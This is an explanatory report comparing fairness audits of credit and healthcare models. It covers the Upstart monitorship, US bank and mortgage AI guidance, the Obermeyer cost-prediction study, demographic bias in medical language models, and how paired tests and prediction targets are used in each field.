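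The monitor published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. The last, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into one. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, which triggered a search for a less discriminatory alternative. The monitor did not control for credit risk at this stage, so the ratio doesn't show that Upstart treated equally risky applicants differently.

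Upstart's approval ratios for Hispanic applicants also changed over time, which a single audit would have missed. The ratios were favourable in early 2021. A year later Upstart reported an adverse ratio, though still above 0.90, according to the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

The monitor found an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended applying the same methods to future updates. Upstart agreed to most of this, including an improved disparate impact test before every update and the 0.90 trigger. A lender that uses language models will face the same problem more often, because vendors release new versions within months.

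The monitorship was unusually open, but it had limits. Relman Colfax, the monitor, reported that safeguards for confidential data made the testing much slower than an internal or regulatory review. The public reports left out the details of Upstart's accuracy measure, and the monitor never validated a newer debiasing method that Upstart said it had adopted. The monitor also didn't examine marketing, and it warned in its final report that equal approvals shouldn't reassure a lender whose marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants.

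Summaries can also omit important qualifications. Upstart's independent monitor found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were below its threshold for further review. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) announced that the monitor had found no disparities in pricing.

### The disagreement over an alternative model

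Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Both measured a model's error by dividing past loans into parts, training the model on all but one part, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this until every part had served as the test. With five parts, the monitor estimated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's scale. The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty when it put a model into use, so an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the current model's should count as serving the business equally well.

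Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts and tests whether the difference between them is greater than chance would produce. If an alternative's error were 6 points worse on every part, the monitor would accept it because 6 is less than 10, but Upstart would reject it because such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Upstart's method is better for detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, for the same reason that a paired test is more precise than a comparison of unrelated applicants. But a consistent difference can be too small to matter to the business. The monitor tested this by training a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of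 the later loans. This supports the monitor's position, although the test was not entirely fair because the monitor had used data from the later period to decide which inputs to remove.

A weakness of the monitor's range is that it depends on how much testing the lender does. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart normally runs, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although a given error would have the same business consequences. It would be better to base the tolerance on the money at stake or on the losses of accuracy that the lender accepts elsewhere. Upstart typically required a new model to reduce the error by at least 1 point to justify the cost of updating, so it would be hard for the company to argue that a smaller loss matters.

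The two sides never resolved the dispute. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Since the July 2026 change to Regulation B, a monitor making the same legal argument about personal loans would have to rely mainly on state law.

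### What US bank examiners look for

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and covers what US law had called artificial intelligence, including ordinary language models. The framework fills part of a gap in federal guidance on model risk. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had replaced that guidance in April, but the new version excluded generative AI, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

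The OCC's (2026) framework explicitly covers credit decisions. It lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Scrutiny depends on the harm a failure could cause, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start transactions by itself could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same logic, a model that suggests denials deserves more attention than one that drafts staff memos.

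According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), under the OCC's framework a bank may reassess each use of super intelligence when it changes materially, keep an inventory of its systems, and monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance. These steps are optional. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

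Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for ignoring the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and for letting banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also wants independent audits of lending models.

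The OCC can partly answer this criticism because the framework states that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and Regulation B already requires specific reasons for a denial, as Better Markets (2026) itself pointed out in August. But a general reminder to obey the law doesn't instruct examiners to request paired tests or override rates by group. The criticism is therefore stronger as a complaint about what examiners will look for than as a claim that the framework leaves applicants without legal protection.

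Better Markets also argued that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The framework does discuss their role, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, it says they "may" name accountable executives and receive information about important uses, without requiring either.

### Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae

Many US mortgage lenders are not banks, so the OCC doesn't examine them. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae can set rules for these lenders by contract, because most lenders want to sell loans to them. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac has required lenders and servicers that use AI in this business to maintain policies for identifying, measuring and managing its risks, to audit their systems regularly, and to separate duties so that people don't check their own work. To meet Fannie Mae's disclosure requirement, a lender has to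 keep its inventory of AI uses up to date.

These requirements concern governance in general and set no maximum gap between groups. A lender could meet them with a well-documented system that it had never tested for disparities, so it still has to choose its own fairness tests and thresholds. The records described above would be useful for both governance and fairness audits, since they show which model the lender was using on a given date, who had checked it and what they found.

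## How fairness audits differ in healthcare

Hospitals and health insurers use models to decide who gets extra care, how urgently to see a patient and which treatment to recommend. Auditors can check these models with the same basic tools they use on credit models, including paired tests and outcome audits. The results are harder to interpret, because a patient's age, sex or ancestry can be medically relevant and more treatment isn't always better.

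### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known fairness audits in healthcare, examined a conventional scoring model at a large academic hospital. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so a model scores the patients and the programme takes those with the highest scores. The audited model predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

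Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. If two patients are equally ill but one costs $9,000 a year and the other $7,200, a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 would admit only the first. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

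Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that models of this kind predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Removing race as an input would not have helped either, because the model didn't use it.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the gap by simulating a fairer cutoff. They replaced the healthiest white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the borderline patients in both groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers tested the effect of replacing the cost target separately, by training new models on the same records, although later accounts, such as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, attribute the 46.5% figure to that change.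 Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the model's developer on a score that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it could still underestimate the needs of a group with poor access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

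### The same choice in credit

A lender has to make a similar choice when it trains a model:

| Target in credit | Nearest target in healthcare | Main weakness in credit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Illness | The lender observes it only for applicants it approved |
| Profit | Cost | It depends on the price the borrower accepted as well as on risk |
| Past approval | Past treatment | It repeats any stricter standard that underwriters applied to one group |

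Default is usually the best of the three because a missed payment means much the same thing in every group. The hospital had cost records for every patient, but cost was a poor measure of illness. A lender's default records are a better measure but are less complete.

Profit is a more misleading target for a model to predict. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited earned more on loans to women than on loans to men, apparently because it had charged women too much for their risk. A model trained to predict profit from those records could rank women as better customers without revealing that their interest rates were too high.

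Adding an input can also make a model worse if the model is trained on a flawed target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that a developer should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is associated with the recorded target and the true outcome in opposite directions. Suppose a lender trains a model on past approvals, and its underwriters favoured existing customers, but those customers repaid slightly less often than similar applicants. Including "existing customer" as an input would help the model predict approvals but make it worse at identifying people who repay.

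Another warning sign is an input that measures access to a service instead of risk. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to stroke, but both are common in the records of people who use a lot of healthcare. In credit, the number of loans someone has had could be a similar input, since it partly reflects how often lenders have approved that person.

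### Audits of medical language models

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, ran a paired test on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. They wrote each case in 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version gave no social details, and the other 31 each added a description such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. They ran every version through nine models, which produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six per model for each version.

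The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They were more likely to recommend advanced scans such as CT and MRI for patients described as having high incomes, while they often recommended basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. The main differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

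The comparison with doctors' judgement makes this stronger evidence than a paired test alone, because some social details matter medically. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover. But the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the prompts explicitly stated the patient's group.

Vohra and Ravikiran got a different result in a newer test that used names instead of stating each patient's group. In their triage cases, they found no significant difference by race or sex in five models current in 2026, though with only 12 patient profiles they could easily have missed a small one. As in lending, either the newer models or the weaker signal from names could explain the change. Running the 31 descriptions from Omar and colleagues on current models would help show which.

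In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied patients' sex and race together in emergency triage. Models generally treated men and women differently, and the difference was largest in certain racial groups, so testing each trait separately would have understated it. The study also found that language models handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than conventional models did. A hospital could therefore have a good medical reason to adopt a language model with a demographic disparity that still needs to be fixed.

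The direction of bias can vary within one model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on tasks including diagnosis and treatment. Qwen more often suggested transferring uninsured patients, but judged that women needed less pain medication. Bias related to income, insurance, sex and ethnicity was more common than bias related to education.

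*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 24 studies published up to mid-2024, and 22 of them found bias. This is good evidence that bias was common in the models studied, but 22 out of 24 is not the chance that a hospital's current model is biased. The studies cover older models, and null results may be underrepresented because researchers are less likely to publish them.

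### When a patient's group may be a valid input

Doctors have argued for years over an equation that estimates kidney function from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function.

The multiplier could delay treatment. In the United States, patients with failing kidneys can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. The multiplier raises an unadjusted result of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient has to wait while an otherwise identical white patient joins the list. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), from the US health department's civil rights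 office, linked the equation to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients.

Defenders replied that removing race would make estimates less accurate for Black patients, and that underestimates can also do harm. Doctors may withhold a useful drug or reduce its dose because they think the kidneys can't clear it. A replacement equation from 2021 leaves out race, but in its developers' tests, its estimates were typically about 4 units too low for Black people and 4 too high for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives better estimates without using race. This seems the best way to resolve the dispute where the test is available, because it measures the patient's body directly instead of guessing from race.

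Language models can reproduce such formulas from old text. *Same child, different risk* cites a 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in medicine. An auditor should therefore ask a medical model to estimate kidney function for a Black patient and check which equation it uses.

A doctor normally uses a prediction to help the patient it describes, while a lender may use it to turn the applicant away. This difference explains better than accuracy alone why medicine tolerates group data more than lending does. Adding race and sex also improved calibration in Coots and colleagues' lending model, yet the lender couldn't lawfully use them.

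That reason is much weaker when patients compete for something scarce, such as a transplant or a place in a care programme. An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* warned that SOFA, a score for severe illness, mispredicts deaths in a way that could divert resources from Black patients. When a hospital uses a model to ration care, the auditor should be almost as sceptical of group data as in lending.

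### Which errors harm whom

Loan applicants nearly always prefer approval to denial and a lower interest rate to a higher one, although a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off. In medicine, it can be hard to tell which group a model has favoured. The systematic review cites a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted death for about 57% of white patients and up to 62% of Black patients. A doctor might respond to a higher predicted risk by paying closer attention or by giving up on treatment sooner.

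The adverse impact ratio is a poor guide here because it assumes that one answer is better for everybody. Suppose a triage model sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 200 in each group urgently need care:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients the model flags | 190 | 160 |
| Other patients the model flags | 110 | 140 |
| Total flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Urgent patients the model misses | 10 | 40 |

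The ratio is exactly 1, yet the model misses four times as many urgent patients in group B. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes the general point that how serious an error is depends on context. An auditor should report missed emergencies and false alarms separately, and ask clinicians how serious each kind is before seeing the results.

### Whether the auditor can see the true outcome

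Hospitals also face selective labels, because they find many diseases only in patients they test. Treatment can change the outcome that a model predicted. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks wrong in the record. Lending has a milder form of this problem, because a high interest rate can cause a default.

Medical measurements may also be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through a finger clip, can give readings that are too high for patients with darker skin, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights. A paired test can't detect this, because both versions of the case contain the same wrong reading. An auditor has to compare the device's readings with laboratory blood tests, just as a credit auditor compares extracted income with the original pay stubs.

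### Group data, overrides and appeals

Hospitals routinely record patients' age and sex, and usually their race, so auditors can often compare groups without estimating membership from names and addresses. Some records are late or missing, but hospitals don't face the general ban on asking for this information that applies to most lenders.

A clinician can correct a model more easily than an underwriter can, because the clinician can examine the patient. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors who could refer patients to the care programme corrected only a small part of the model's bias, much less than training the model to predict a better target would have. An auditor shouldn't count human review as a safeguard without measuring how often clinicians overrule the model for each group and whether they were right to.

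Rejected borrowers receive a denial letter, but patients whom the cost model ranked too low hadn't applied for anything, and nobody had to tell them that they had missed a place. The closest equivalent to a credit denial notice in healthcare is an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, because the insurer generally has to give reasons and allow an appeal.

Patients can request their records to find out more. Under a privacy rule that HHS finalised in November 2026, providers will have 15 days to answer such requests (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The limit is now 30 days, and providers must comply by 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). Faster access will help patients who already suspect a problem. But a chart may not show that a model influenced the decision, and one patient's chart can't show that similar patients from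 another group fared better.

### The US rule on patient care decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation that implements it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has a section on "patient care decision support tools", which include anything used to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a language model.

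The section bars hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

What counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources. In January 2025, the civil rights office suggested asking vendors about a tool's inputs, testing whether its output varies with a patient's group, letting staff override it and auditing it in real use. None of these steps is compulsory. The administration changed shortly after the office made these suggestions, so they are an uncertain guide to enforcement in late 2026.

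The rule is narrower than credit law in one respect. ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction, but the rule's section on decision tools does not cover tools for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination could still apply if a scheduling chatbot offered some groups later appointments.

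The duty to identify risky tools also focuses on inputs, but the flaw in the cost model was the outcome it predicted. A hospital could have listed that model because it used age and sex, checked those two inputs carefully and still missed the gap between Black and white patients.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). The section on decision tools was still in the regulation in mid-July 2026, and HHS does not appear to have changed it since.

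Disparate impact is the larger uncertainty. On 23 July 2026, two days after the amended Regulation B took effect, HHS announced it was ending disparate impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so federal enforcement was the main remedy left.

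Section 1557 is a separate law, but its ban on race discrimination and its enforcement procedures come from Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, which criticises the change, argues that Section 1557 was also meant to cover disparate impact. LeadingAge points out that the July rule amended only the Title VI regulations. Even so, HHS is unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial disparity now that it has rejected disparate impact under Title VI. The duties to identify and reduce risk are more secure because they require reasonable efforts whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, so a hospital that ran no tests would still be in a weak position.

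### One paired test in two settings

Suppose an auditor takes 200 mortgage applications from women in their early forties and makes a copy of each that describes a man. The auditor then does the same with 200 emergency cases in which a woman of about the same age has lower abdominal pain. In the emergency cases, the model has to decide whether to order a pregnancy test and whether to give pain relief immediately.

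For each question, the auditor subtracts the difference that the person's sex justifies from the difference in the model's answers:

unjustified gap = observed gap − justified gap

| Question | Yes for women | Yes for men | Observed gap (points) | Justified gap (points) | Unjustified gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the loan? | 71% | 74% | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Order a pregnancy test? | 94% | 0% | +94 | +100 | −6 |
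| Give pain relief now? | 61.5% | 70.5% | −9 | 0 | −9 |

For a loan, the law allows no difference in how men and women with the same finances are treated, even if the women repay more reliably. The auditor only has to check whether the two answers match and doesn't need an expert to judge what the right decision was.

Treating men and women identically would be dangerous when deciding whether to order a pregnancy test. Pain in the lower abdomen can come from an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can be fatal. A model that never ordered the test would treat men and women alike but miss these pregnancies. The model in the table looks unfair because of its 94-point gap, but its real fault is that it didn't order the test for 12 of the 200 women.

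The standard for pain relief is the same as for the loan, assuming clinicians judged both versions of each case equally painful. If the model gave relief only to the man in 25 pairs and only to the woman in 7, McNemar's formula gives a p-value of about 0.0015, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is hard to decide how large a gap is justified. If the clinicians believe that women exaggerate pain, they might call a lower rate of pain relief for women appropriate, and the bias would not show up in the formula's result. They should therefore set the right answer for each version before they see the model's output, and cite a medical reason for every difference. The auditor should also count the wrong answers for each version, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

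The justified gap for race will usually be zero in the hospital too. If the auditor changed only Robinson's name to one that people perceive as white, she would still need the pregnancy test and the same pain relief.

### Methods each field could borrow

Lenders could test their targets before they train anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and drawn from only 3% of the available records. Its method measures how readily a model learns each target for each group, and it identified the less biased target even with this small sample. A mortgage lender could compare default, a single missed payment and profit in the same way. For most other loans, lenders would first have to estimate applicants' race, which could distort the comparison.

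Lenders could also learn from randomised trials. A lender could approve a small random share of applicants just below its cutoff and track their repayments, which would provide some of the outcomes that are missing because of selective labels. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and borrowers who defaulted would damage their credit records, so it should exclude anyone who clearly couldn't afford the payments.

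Hospitals could search for less discriminatory alternatives, as lenders do. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost was such an alternative, and nobody found it until outside researchers obtained the records. Before buying a model, a hospital could require vendors to report results for several prediction targets.

The repayment test also has a medical counterpart. If 10% of the CT scans a model recommends for men find serious disease, compared with 18% for women, the model may require stronger signs of illness before recommending a scan for a woman. As with default rates, averages can be misleading, so the auditor should focus on patients the model only just recommended.

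Of the credit practices that hospitals could adopt, patients would most notice being given specific reasons for a denial. A hospital could tell patients when a model's score kept them out of a care programme, list the main factors and offer a review by a clinician. This would be impractical for every triage decision in a busy emergency department, but enrolment decisions are slower and fewer. A patient who learned that the score was based on past spending could then contest that factor.
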